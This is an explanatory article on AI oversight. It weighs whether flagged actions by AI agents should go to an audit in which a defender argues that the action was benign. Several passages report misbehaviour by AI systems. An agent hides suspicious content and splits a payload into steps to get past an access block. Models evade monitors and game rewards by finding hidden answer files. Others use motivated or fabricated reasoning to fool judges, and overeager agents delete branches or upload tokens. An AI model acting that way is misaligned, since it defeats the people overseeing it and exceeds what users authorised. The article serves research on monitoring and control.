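# Audits with a designated defender who argues that flagged AI behavior is benign

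## False alarms in automated monitoring and the roles in an audit with a defense

An audit with a designated defender is a procedure for reviewing the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or calling other software. Companies that use agents often run a second program, called a monitor, to flag suspicious actions. Many of the flagged actions are harmless, and someone has to sort them from the rest. In the audit, one AI system argues that a flagged action was benign or that the monitor misread it, much as defense counsel argues for a defendant in a criminal trial, and a judge hears the argument before deciding.

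### Flags, false alarms and misses

A monitor is a model or program that reads an agent's actions and marks some as suspicious. It has at least a log of the commands the agent ran, the files the agent changed and the output that came back. Many monitors also read the user's messages and the agent's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. The log leaves out events outside the agent's view, such as which of its files another program later used.

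The monitor marks an action with a flag, which opens an investigation. The agent that took the action is then called the investigated agent. A false alarm is a benign action treated as harmful. A miss is a harmful action that the monitor does not flag, or that it flags but a later stage wrongly clears.

Most monitors produce something like a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an action is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also flags more benign ones, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both missed harmful actions and false alarms requires a better monitor or more material for it to read.

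Harmful actions are presumably rare, so most of the flags raised by even a decent monitor are false. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the benign ones. It raises 90 true flags and 4,995 false ones (5% of 99,900). Its precision, the share of flagged actions that are harmful, is 90 out of 5,085, or 1.8%.

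An audit can then add a defense stage, in which a defender argues that each flagged action is benign and a judge either clears the action or lets the flag stand. Suppose this stage clears 90% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones.

| | Harmful | Benign | Precision | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 99,900 | | |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 90% |
| Still flagged after the defense | 81 | about 500 | about 14% | 81% |

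A person working through the flags would now find a harmful action in about one of every seven files, up from one in 56 or 57. But the judge also cleared nine harmful actions that the monitor had caught, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage each of them can do.

The same result comes out faster in odds. Before any monitoring, the odds that an action is harmful are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio: how often the evidence turns up when the action is harmful, divided by how often it turns up when the action is benign. For the monitor's flag the ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18, which brings the odds to 1 to 55.5. For a flag that survives the defense the ratio is 0.90/0.10 = 9, because 90% of the true flags survive and only 10% of the false ones do. So

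(1/55.5) × 9 ≈ 0.162,

and odds of 0.162 to 1 are a probability of 0.162/1.162, or about 14%. To reach even odds the defense stage would need a ratio of 55.5. If it went on clearing 10% of the true flags, it would have to clear more than 98% of the false ones.

These rates are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple. A ratio of 9 is harder to get than it may look, because it has to hold among flagged actions. The monitor has already flagged every benign action that reaches the judge, and if the judge is a similar model given the same log, it may well rate those actions as suspicious for the same reasons.

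A simpler alternative to a defense stage is to raise the monitor's threshold. To get down to 500 false flags this way, the monitor would have to flag 0.5% of benign actions instead of 5%. If it still caught more than 81% of the harmful actions at that threshold, the defense would be a waste of effort, but if it caught only 60%, for example, the defense would be well worth having. Error rates for a defense therefore mean little without a comparison to the same monitor at a higher threshold.

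### How monitors misread behavior

Some false alarms occur because the monitor misinterprets the text. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) give several examples in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*. They asked six open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and ethics, and planted a hint toward a particular answer in each prompt. One hint was a line stating that a Stanford professor favored some option. Another was a snippet of validation code that accepted only answer C. A monitor then read the model's reasoning and decided whether it showed misconduct, such as relying on a leaked answer.

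In one case the hint was a block of metadata that gave the answer as C. The model wrote that its own analysis pointed to B and that the metadata might be wrong, and it stayed with B. The monitor still reported that the model had relied on the metadata and called this a bias-driven shortcut. On an ethics question with the validation code, the model worked through the scenarios and answered D, which was correct. GPT-4o mini, acting as the monitor, faulted the model because D conflicted with the answer the code implied. On a chemistry problem, the model tried out possible reaction steps, and a monitor mistook this for circular thinking and flagged it.

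A defender could easily have answered the charge in the metadata case, since the transcript contains the sentence that refutes it. Yang and colleagues show a monitor making the opposite mistake. The model openly relies on a metadata hint, and the monitor accepts this as reasonable use of the information provided.

It is harder to say how common the misreadings are. Yang and colleagues report over-sensitivity that averages between 31% and 59% across the six models, against 1% to 4% for hint-following that escaped the monitor. However, they estimated over-sensitivity by multiplying the share of all responses that the monitor flagged by the share in which the model kept its original answer. This is accurate only if the monitor flags responses that keep the original answer as often as those that follow the hint. For example, if a model follows the hint in 20% of responses and keeps its answer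 in the other 80%, a perfect monitor would flag only the 20% and raise no false alarms, but the calculation would still give an over-sensitivity of 16%.

For the largest model, the product was 59%, so the monitor must have flagged at least 59% of its responses. The model switched to the hinted answer in only about 20% of responses, so roughly four in ten or more drew a flag without such a switch. That rate is high, but it comes from quiz questions with planted hints, which are very different from the work agents do.

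When the monitor is a language model, the choice of model also partly determines the threshold for flagging behavior. On the same material, GPT-4o mini raised the most false alarms of the candidates and missed little, while GPT-5 nano rarely raised a false alarm but missed more.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real agents. It studies reward hacking, in which an agent games the score instead of doing the task. In one case, an agent had to work out which messy billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answer file in a public repository, converted it to the required format and received full marks. Another run did the task honestly and received the same marks.

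Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model could detect reward hacking when given only the task description, the log of the agent's side of the run and the final result. The paper reports a sample of 40 runs, some hacked and some honest, from 26 tasks, but the error rates give whole numbers of runs only if there were 40 of each kind. By majority vote over three attempts at each run, the model missed 65% of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Its accuracy on single attempts was 36%, which is below chance if the sample was evenly split. A flag from this model has a likelihood ratio of 0.35/0.625, or 0.56, so it should make the charge slightly less believable. The sample is too small to expect the ratio to stay below 1 elsewhere, but the result suggests that judges who have only the log may do poorly.

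Zheng and colleagues think the problem is that the log lacks the facts needed to settle the question. Their system also records what happened on the machine that hosts the test, including what went into the scoring and where the reward came from. With that evidence, it reached a verdict on 126 of 144 runs and was right on 96% of those. Among 50 honest runs on tasks that contained a loophole, it wrongly flagged 3 and left 10 undecided. It certified none of 60 deliberate exploits as clean, although it found only an unused loophole in 2 and could not decide 8. The comparison with the log-only model is not quite fair, because the samples differed and the full system could abstain, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that missing evidence explains much of what looks like bad judgment. A defender who has the same log as the judge cannot supply that evidence.

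### Monitoring inside OpenAI

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses one of its own models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to review its staff's sessions with coding agents after they end, including the chain of thought. Within 30 minutes, the monitor assigns each suspicious session a category and a severity level. OpenAI's published figures cover five months, in which the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert and went to human reviewers, and many of those came from employees deliberately provoking bad behavior as a test. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims.

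A monitor that flagged 5% of ten million sessions would give its reviewers half a million files. OpenAI's reviewers received about seven moderate alerts a day, so they did not face the flood of false alarms in the worked example, at least at this level of severity. A threshold this high may miss a good deal, though, and OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic without more red-teaming and more control evaluations. Control evaluations test whether safeguards hold when a model is made to act against them. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees reported separately, but those are only the ones a person noticed. IT Brief UK does not break down the 1,000 alerts into real problems and false alarms, so the precision is also unknown.

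OpenAI widened the system later in the year. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, describes monitoring of all tool-using work by Astra models inside the company, with alerts that page people who can stop a job. A parallel system covers tool use by outside customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same release reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

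Flags are not confirmed misconduct, and their number can fall because a model behaves better or because its behavior is harder to monitor. The count alone doesn't show which happened. OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, but OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage.

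OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. A defense would probably come near the end of such a chain, after the flag and before the human response.

### The roles in an audit

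An audit with a defense assigns three roles after a monitor flags an action. The accuser argues that the action was harmful. The defender argues that it was benign or that the monitor misread it. The judge, a model or a person, hears the arguments and decides whether to clear the action.

In one incident from OpenAI's logs, reported by IT Brief UK, an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction. It obscured suspicious content and split the construction of a payload into small steps so that no single step looked bad. Eventually it switched to an approach that respected the limits. An accuser would emphasize the concealment, while a defender would point to how the episode ended and to OpenAI's finding that the wording of the developer's prompt had encouraged the behavior. After OpenAI rewrote the prompt, similar incidents became rarer but did not stop,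 so the defender would have been only partly right.

The designers of an audit choose who argues for the defense. A separate defender is another model that took no part in the flagged action. It receives the record and is assigned to argue that the action was benign. It has no other information unless it can run its own checks.

Alternatively, the investigated agent can speak for itself. It may be able to point to an instruction or file the monitor missed that explains the action. But if the action was harmful, the hearing gives the agent a chance to escape blame.

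The mildest version has a reviewer who is instructed to discard false alarms, and no advocate. It resembles a second look, in which someone with no assigned side reviews the flagged actions again, but the instruction biases the reviewer toward clearing them.

Much of the relevant evidence comes from research on similar arrangements under other names. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge that is usually weaker than they are. An audit with both an accuser and a defender is a debate about a flag. In a consultancy, one model argues for one answer without an opponent, as a defender does in an audit with no accuser. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model tries to convince a weaker checker, which should accept only true claims. An audit that relies on agents to check each other is also open to collusion, in which those agents cooperate against the overseer's interest. For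 example, a defender might knowingly cover for the agent under investigation.

There are three main positions on what should happen between the flag and the verdict. The first is that a defender should argue the benign reading of every flagged action, because a monitor that looks for misconduct tends to overlook innocent explanations unless someone is assigned to look for them. The second is that the judge should rule on what the agent did and ignore its explanations, because an agent that has misbehaved can still give a plausible explanation. The classifier that screens actions in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code works this way. The third is that a challenger should argue against whatever verdict the judge is about to give, whether it clears or condemns the agent.

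## The case for assigning a defender

The best argument for a partisan defender comes from an economics paper, *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), and is about who looks for evidence. The paper explains why an institution that wants the truth might still hire people to work for one side only.

### Why a lone investigator neglects one side

In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a decision maker chooses between two opposing causes and a status quo that favors neither. For a flagged action, the options would be to confirm the flag, to clear the action, or to leave the case open, perhaps for a human to decide. Hard evidence may exist for either cause, but nobody can verify how much effort someone else puts into finding it. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), which extends the model, explains that pay therefore has to depend on the decision, because decisions are easier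 to verify than information.

Suppose a company hires a single investigator on these terms. It can't pay for open cases, since the investigator could leave a case open by doing nothing, so it pays a bonus for a decisive verdict in either direction. But an investigator who finds both signs of harm and an innocent explanation ends up with an open case, because the two cancel out, and earns no more than one who found nothing.

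Let each search succeed with probability q, independently of the other. Searching one side gives a decisive verdict with probability q. Searching both gives one only when exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2q(1 − q). The extra search therefore adds

2q(1 − q) − q = q(1 − 2q).

| q | Decisive verdict, one side searched | Decisive verdict, both sides searched | Gain from the extra search |
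|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.42 | −0.28 |

If a search takes the investigator one unit of effort, then at q = 0.3 the bonus must be at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3 units, to make the extra search worthwhile. The company pays the bonus 42% of the time, so it spends 3.5 units on average for 2 units of work. At q = 0.5 or above, no bonus is large enough.

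The problem is worse if the investigator searches one side at a time. Once the investigator has evidence of harm, stopping guarantees a decisive verdict, and looking for an innocent explanation can only lower the probability of such a verdict to 1 − q. So the investigator stops, whatever q is.

Suppose the company assigns the innocent side to a defender and pays the defender for each step the verdict moves toward clearance. If the accuser has found evidence, the defender's evidence moves the verdict from confirmed to open. If the accuser has found nothing, it moves the verdict from open to cleared. The verdict moves one step in either case, so a search earns the defender q steps of pay on average. At q = 0.5, where no bonus could make the lone investigator search both sides, a payment of 2 units per step is enough to make the defender search.

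This scheme overpays somewhat. A defender who does nothing still gets paid for one step whenever the accuser also finds nothing. With q = 0.5 and an accuser who always searches, a defender who also searches earns 2 units on average for 1 unit of effort. Beniers and colleagues show that the surplus disappears if the two sides search in turn, because the employer can then see what the accuser found and pay the defender only for moving the verdict from there. Searching in turn is slower, but an audit already runs roughly in this order, since the flag comes before the defense. If the judge clears actions by default, the defender doesn't need to search until the accuser has found something.

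Nakao and Tsumagari (2012) describe a related conflict in *The Inquisitor Judge's Trilemma*. They study a criminal trial judge with several tasks, including collecting evidence of guilt and of innocence, and find that incentives to do one task better can make the judge do another worse.

### The evidence a monitor has little reason to seek

Suppose a monitor flags a coding agent for deleting 400 files from a shared folder. The log contains the command, the file names and an option that suppressed the usual warnings, which is enough to support an accusation. Evidence for an innocent explanation would mostly be outside the log. The user may have approved the deletion in an earlier session, or the work ticket may ask for an empty folder before each release. The company's standard cleanup script may also suppress warnings by default, and a nightly job may restore the folder.

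A monitor that reads only the log can't find any of this. One with wider access still has little reason to look, because it already has evidence of harm and further evidence could only undermine it. The comparison with the lone investigator is loose, since developers do penalize monitors for false alarms. But they usually do so by adjusting how the monitor interprets the log, which doesn't make it look for the ticket.

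At the 1.8% precision of the earlier worked example, about 98% of the files concern a benign action. Someone who searches those files for the neglected innocent explanations should often find them, if they left a trace.

An explanation can be true and still not justify everything an AI did. For example, permission to empty a folder doesn't cover deleting a colleague's only copy of a dataset. The defender would find the permission, but someone else would have to find the dataset, so the audit has an advocate on each side.

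*Decision Rules and Information Provision* (Iossa and Palumbo, 2002) contains a serious counterargument. It compares two partisans, who each look once for proof of the true state, with an honest neutral investigator who looks twice, so the total amount of searching is the same. Each look finds proof with probability μ. The neutral investigator reports any proof found, so it reaches the decision maker with probability 1 − (1 − μ)². Only the partisan whom the truth favors will report proof, so with partisans the probability is just μ. At μ = 0.5, the probabilities are 75% with the neutral investigator and 50% with the partisans. Partisans are therefore worth having only if they search harder than a neutral investigator would or do something else of value.

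Iossa and Palumbo think partisan advocates help keep watch on the decision maker. A party that holds back evidence, and knows that its opponent does the same, has more reason to appeal against a bad decision and a better chance of proving it wrong. They conclude that partisans are better suited to a decision maker with wide discretion, while a neutral investigator is better suited to one bound by rules. On this view, a judge told to weigh everything in the file needs a defender more than a judge who may clear an action only if there is a matching written authorization.

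### Competing parties and the burden of proof

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) set aside the effort of searching and assume that the parties already have the information, which they can hide but not falsify. A sophisticated decision maker understands the parties' motives and draws conclusions from what they leave out, but an unsophisticated one learns only what somebody presents. Opposed parties help the unsophisticated decision maker because each side usually wants to show what the other would like to hide. If both sides are perfectly informed, everything relevant comes out.

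A language model reading a long log is probably closer to the unsophisticated kind of judge. In Yang and colleagues' metadata case, for example, the monitor overlooked a sentence that refuted its charge. Opposed parties could help such a judge, but if they have only the log, they also lack the facts that Zheng and colleagues found missing from it. Language models can also misquote or invent evidence, so the judge has to be able to check what they cite. Debate theory studies this problem.

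Competition also changes which evidence the judge hears. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court as comparing each side's most favorable piece of evidence, and an ideal neutral investigator as averaging all the evidence. Neither method is better in every case. The most damning fact and the best excuse may be all a judge needs to assess a single deletion, but those two extremes could easily mislead a judge assessing a flagged pattern across hundreds of commands.

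Often neither side will find anything, and the judge still has to rule. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argues that the advantage of hearing both sides lies in these cases. He compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two interested parties. Even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, the adversarial procedure is strictly better, because the arbitrator can assign the burden of proof and so learn something from an inconclusive contest. The burden should go to the better-informed party, whose silence is more revealing. In an earlier version of the paper, Shin (1996) attributes the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which isn't true of the arbitrator's own information.

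Suppose the defender can read the user's messages and the work tickets, and finds an authorization for 90% of benign actions and for no harmful ones. The accuser has only the log, and finds proof of harm for 30% of harmful actions and for no benign ones. Neither side finds evidence for 70% of harmful actions and 10% of benign ones. The likelihood ratio of harmful to benign is therefore 7, so the lack of evidence from both sides suggests that the action was harmful. If the accuser had the better access and the two success rates were reversed, the ratio would be 1/7, and the same lack of evidence would suggest that the action was benign.

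The base rate matters as well as access. With the monitor's precision of 1.8%, the odds of harm before the hearing are 1 to 55.5. A likelihood ratio of 7 raises them to about 0.126 to 1, or a probability of 11%. A judge who picks the more likely explanation would still clear the action, even though the defender had every opportunity to find an authorization and failed. Letting the flag stand makes sense only if a miss is at least eight times as bad as a false alarm. That is plausible for a deleted production database but not for an untidy code change, so a company might well put the burden of proof on the defender for severe flags and on the accuser for minor ones.

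The burden of proof matters less if the judge can investigate. Demougin and Fluet (2008), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, find that guidelines on the burden of proof help courts reach an efficient outcome when they passively hear evidence, but are unnecessary when courts take a more active role. A judge with access to the tickets and messages could look up the authorization directly.

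### A defender who disagrees with the judge

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2008) makes a case for disagreement that doesn't rely on pay. The adviser wants the same outcome as the decision maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. The decision maker has to choose a number as close as possible to an unknown true value, which in an audit could be the seriousness of a flagged action. The adviser can work to obtain noisy evidence about that value.

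Let σ₀² be the uncertainty before the evidence arrives, σ̃² the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and μ the distance between the two opinions. The evidence gets a weight of ρ and the prior opinion gets the rest, so the disagreement shrinks from μ to (1 − ρ)μ. If both people see the evidence, the adviser's gain from obtaining it is

(σ₀² − σ̃²) + (μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ²).

The first bracket is the value of knowing more, which every adviser gets. The rest is the gain from persuasion, which goes to an adviser who disagrees with the decision maker and expects the evidence to move the decision maker closer to the adviser's opinion. Suppose the evidence is as noisy as the prior, with both variances equal to 1. Then ρ and σ̃² are both 0.5, and an adviser who agrees with the decision maker gains 0.5. An adviser whose opinion is one unit away gains a further 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, for a total of 1.25, or two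 and a half times as much.

If the adviser sees the evidence privately, disagreement leads the adviser to hold back some unwelcome findings. The decision maker anticipates this and treats silence as a bad sign, which gives the adviser another reason to find something to show. Che and Kartik prove that some disagreement is better than none, because a small difference of opinion leads to very little concealment but noticeably more work. If the amount of work is fixed, though, the best adviser is one who agrees with the decision maker. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, finds the same tension in public law, where arrangements that make good use of information often give officials less reason to gather it.

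Wanting a more lenient decision is different from expecting the evidence to support one. An adviser who wants leniency but otherwise shares the decision maker's opinion has no reason to expect the evidence to favor it. When both people see the evidence, the gain is 0.5, the same as for an adviser with no bias. Telling a defender to "get this action cleared" therefore gives it only a preference, while telling it that "most flags like this are false alarms, so there is probably an innocent explanation to find" gives it an opinion, which is accurate if only 1.8% of flags are correct. It is unclear whether the second prompt changes what a model expects to find or only how it writes.

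Che and Kartik also find that the benefit disappears if the adviser makes the decision, because the adviser then has nobody to persuade. That counts against the mildest version of the audit if the reviewer who leans toward clearing also makes the decision. The benefit may also be much smaller if advisers can't prove they have any evidence, so a defender should have to produce documents.

### When the accuser can question the defender

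Fluet and Lanzi (2021) show in *Cross-Examination* that cross-examination can make verdicts worse, because each side may question its opponent instead of finding evidence. Many people would add it to such a procedure to expose what the other side is hiding.

In their example, a patient sues a doctor after a treatment causes harm, due either to poor care or to a condition the patient already had. Half of patients have an old medical record that would show whether they had the condition, and those with an unfavorable record don't disclose it. When a record exists, the doctor's side finds it 70% of the time. The court then reaches the wrong verdict in 20.9% of cases.

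Suppose the doctor's lawyer can now question any patient who submits no record. The questioning always catches a patient who is hiding one, but it also makes some patients with nothing to hide look evasive. If the doctor's side kept searching for records as before, the error rate would stay at 20.9%, with more of the mistakes favoring the doctor. But the doctor's side has no reason to keep searching, because questioning already exposes hidden records. Knowing that nobody has searched, the court becomes more suspicious of patients who don't produce a record. The lawyer can then succeed with much cruder questioning, which makes 92.3% of the patients with nothing to hide look evasive. The error rate rises to 33.4%.

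An accuser in an audit could do the same. Instead of checking whether the deleted files had a backup, it could ask whether the defender had disclosed everything and rely on the suspicion this raises. The defender may also search less, since questioning can make even a truthful report look deceptive, and searching is the main reason to have a defender. Language models don't get tired of searching, but a model with a fixed budget of tool calls faces a similar choice about how to use it.

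Fluet and Lanzi's remedy is re-examination, in which the questioned party's own advocate asks follow-up questions on the points raised. If both advocates are equally skilled, the questioning then reveals as much as a neutral examiner of the same skill would. In a separate set of numerical examples, a decision maker who sees all the evidence is right 80% of the time. With no questioning, accuracy is 73.7%. Cross-examination alone lowers it to between 70.2% and 72.1%, and adding re-examination brings it back to between 73.3% and 74.4%. Re-examination therefore recovers most of the accuracy lost to cross-examination, but the result is hardly better than with no questioning. An audit could reasonably leave out cross-examination or have the judge ask the questions.

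### What replaces pay

Language models aren't paid, a bonus can't motivate them, and they have no other use for the effort they save by stopping early. Except for Che and Kartik's, the arguments for a defender that rest on effort are about what pay rewards, so with language models, prompting or training has to replace pay as the incentive.

A prompt can assign the defender a side, set a minimum amount of searching, and list places to look, such as earlier messages, the ticket and the default settings. The company can also start the defender in a fresh context, so that it doesn't begin from the accuser's conclusions. But a neutral reviewer could have all of these except the assigned side. If it searches just as thoroughly with the same checklist, it is the better choice by Iossa and Palumbo's arithmetic.

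Training can give the defender an incentive closer to pay. A developer could reward the defender according to how far its evidence moves the verdict toward clearance from where the accuser's findings left it. But this would also reward misleading the judge. Most of these economic models assume that nobody can forge evidence, and training would have to enforce that assumption, for instance by giving no reward for claims that the record doesn't support.

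Training also weakens the original argument. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the employer has to base pay on the verdict because nobody can verify the evidence afterwards. A developer who builds test cases knows which actions were harmful, and so can reward a lone investigator for getting the answer right, even when the investigator finds evidence on both sides. The case for a defender is stronger when training uses real flags, because the truth is often unknown and the judge's verdict may be the only signal available. *Partisan Advocates*, a paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, finds that partisans cost less than impartial agents even when pay can depend on the information they provide. But that saving is in wages, and it is hard to say what would correspond to it in training.

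A company could test directly whether a model searches harder when told to defend. It could take a few hundred benign actions that its monitor had flagged and place an authorization for each one somewhere outside the log. The same model would then review every action twice with the same tools and budget, once as a defender and once as a neutral reviewer, and the company would count how often it found the authorization in each role. If the counts were about equal, the argument from effort would give no reason to prefer the defender.

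## The case for judging actions and ignoring explanations

A defender that has found no evidence can still argue persuasively, and the judge may then clear an action for reasons unrelated to whether it was harmful. Critics object that a defense gives a persuasive system a way to influence the verdict. The risk is most obvious when the agent under investigation defends itself. OpenAI notes that an agent trained to complete the user's task is under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle.

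Anthropic designed Claude Code's auto mode so that the judge never sees the agent's explanations of its actions. This judge reviews actions before they happen and decides whether to block them, whereas the judge in an audit decides whether flagged behavior is benign. But the two judges face much the same problem, and Anthropic has published error rates for the one in auto mode.

### How auto mode reviews an action

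Before auto mode, Claude Code by default needed the user's permission to run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests and tended to stop reading them closely. In auto mode, a model decides instead. Anthropic mainly wants to stop overeager behavior, where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. In past incidents, agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

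Many actions never reach the classifier, the model that makes the decision. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review those later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (the commands themselves), and the project's instruction file. According to Anthropic's documentation, a team can write rules in that file, such as "never force push". Anthropic strips out the agent's messages, its descriptions of its commands, and the commands' output.

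The first stage answers yes or no in a single token, without reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The action runs unless this stage objects, in which case a second stage reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. The prompt has the model check the action against more than twenty kinds of action to block, then the exceptions, and then the user's intent. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion.

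A blocked agent is told why it was blocked and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to a human. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry.

Anthropic removes the agent's text from what the classifier reads because the agent could write a persuasive rationalization, for example that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. The classifier should judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said". Anthropic also removes tool output because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection), which can't mislead a classifier that never reads them.

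The agent's words can still enter the review when it delegates work to a second agent. The first agent's instructions then take the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorized. Auto mode therefore also checks the delegation, while it is still recognizable as the first agent's choice.

### Error rates and alternative designs

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first has 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second has 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third has 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company.

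| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic (10,000) | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions (52) | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks (1,000) | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears some harmful actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic regards the 17% miss rate as the most realistic measure of risk because it comes from real cases, but it is also the least precise figure. If it represents 9 misses out of 52, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

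Anthropic also varied how much of the transcript the classifier read. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it perform worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence on the decision. The classifier missed the fewest harmful actions when it read only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

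This is direct but limited evidence for leaving out explanations. Anthropic gives no figures for these variants, and it describes adding the agent's messages and the tool results together, so either could have caused the harm. The messages also commented on the work as it went along, whereas a defender would write a brief about one action.

OpenAI made a different choice for Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the agent's visible updates and tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

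Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a comparison of auto mode and Auto-review under prompt injection, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attacks, and none succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even without a reviewer, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked, and auto mode had almost nothing to stop, so the comparison can't show which reviewer is better designed.

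A miss rate of 17% would be worse for someone who checks every command carefully, but few people seem to do that. In the same August 2026 article, Anthropic describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

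The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of that gap may reflect different kinds of work. The two comparisons make a good case for preferring an action-only classifier to a tired human, but neither includes a judge who hears a defense.

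### Reasoning that changes a monitor's mind

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, isolate the effect of an agent's reasoning on a monitor. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, in five settings. One setting rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and the other four rewarded a fixed preference, such as taking a smaller payoff now instead of a larger one later. They then tested the model with a written set of principles that required the opposite behavior.

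As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and wrote reasoning that distorted them to justify its choice. In one case, the principles favored long-term benefit, and the model justified taking the immediate payoff by suggesting that it might not need the later one a year from then. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, which is reasoning toward a conclusion the reasoner already favors.

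Howe and Carroll used the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, without the extra training, as the monitor. It judged each answer twice, once with only the principles and the final answer, and once with the model's reasoning as well. They counted the answers that the monitor correctly flagged without the reasoning but approved after reading it. The count rose over training in all five settings.

When Howe and Carroll used a more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the reasoning fooled it on only 0 to 2 of about 60 answers, however long the training had lasted. But they note that companies usually monitor models with smaller ones to save time and money. Passing doubtful cases to a larger model may not help, because a small monitor that is fooled by the reasoning won't mark the case as doubtful.

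The experiment has other limits. Howe and Carroll ran each setting once, on one small model, with training data that conflicted entirely with the later principles. The monitor and the model it judged started as the same model, so leniency toward text like its own may have contributed to the result. They also counted the answers on which reasoning misled the monitor but not those on which it helped the monitor catch a violation.

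Still, the result counts against letting the investigated agent explain itself. Motivated reasoning can mislead the monitor even when the chain of thought accurately records how the model reached its decision, so training an agent to be candid would not remove the problem.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) comes closer to the work agents do. It uses 800 recordings of agents carrying out tasks on websites, and nine models judge whether the agent succeeded. Another model rewrote the agent's reasoning but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one recording, the agent needed to select March 30 as a check-in date but clicked March 31. When the reasoning was rewritten to claim that the site had confirmed March 30, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success.

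Invented progress of this kind raised the share of failed tasks that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V accepted as successes by 20 to 30 percentage points. A more confident tone, with no new claims, typically added 5 to 10 points. The judges had evidence refuting the false claims but often didn't check it. A judge in an audit could make the same mistake with a defender's brief unless an accuser points out the contradiction. Debate experiments test how much such an opponent helps.

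### Telling the judge to disregard justifications

A milder remedy is to leave the agent's text in and warn the judge about it. *Gaming the Judge* tested this with a prompt that required the judge to base its decision on the actions and screenshots and warned that the agent's thoughts might be wrong or misleading. Invented claims of progress raised GPT-4o's rate of wrongly accepted failures by 27 points with the standard prompt and by 18 with the warning. For o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the increase fell from 7.5 points to 3. For Pixtral-12B, a weaker model, it fell only from 36 to 32.

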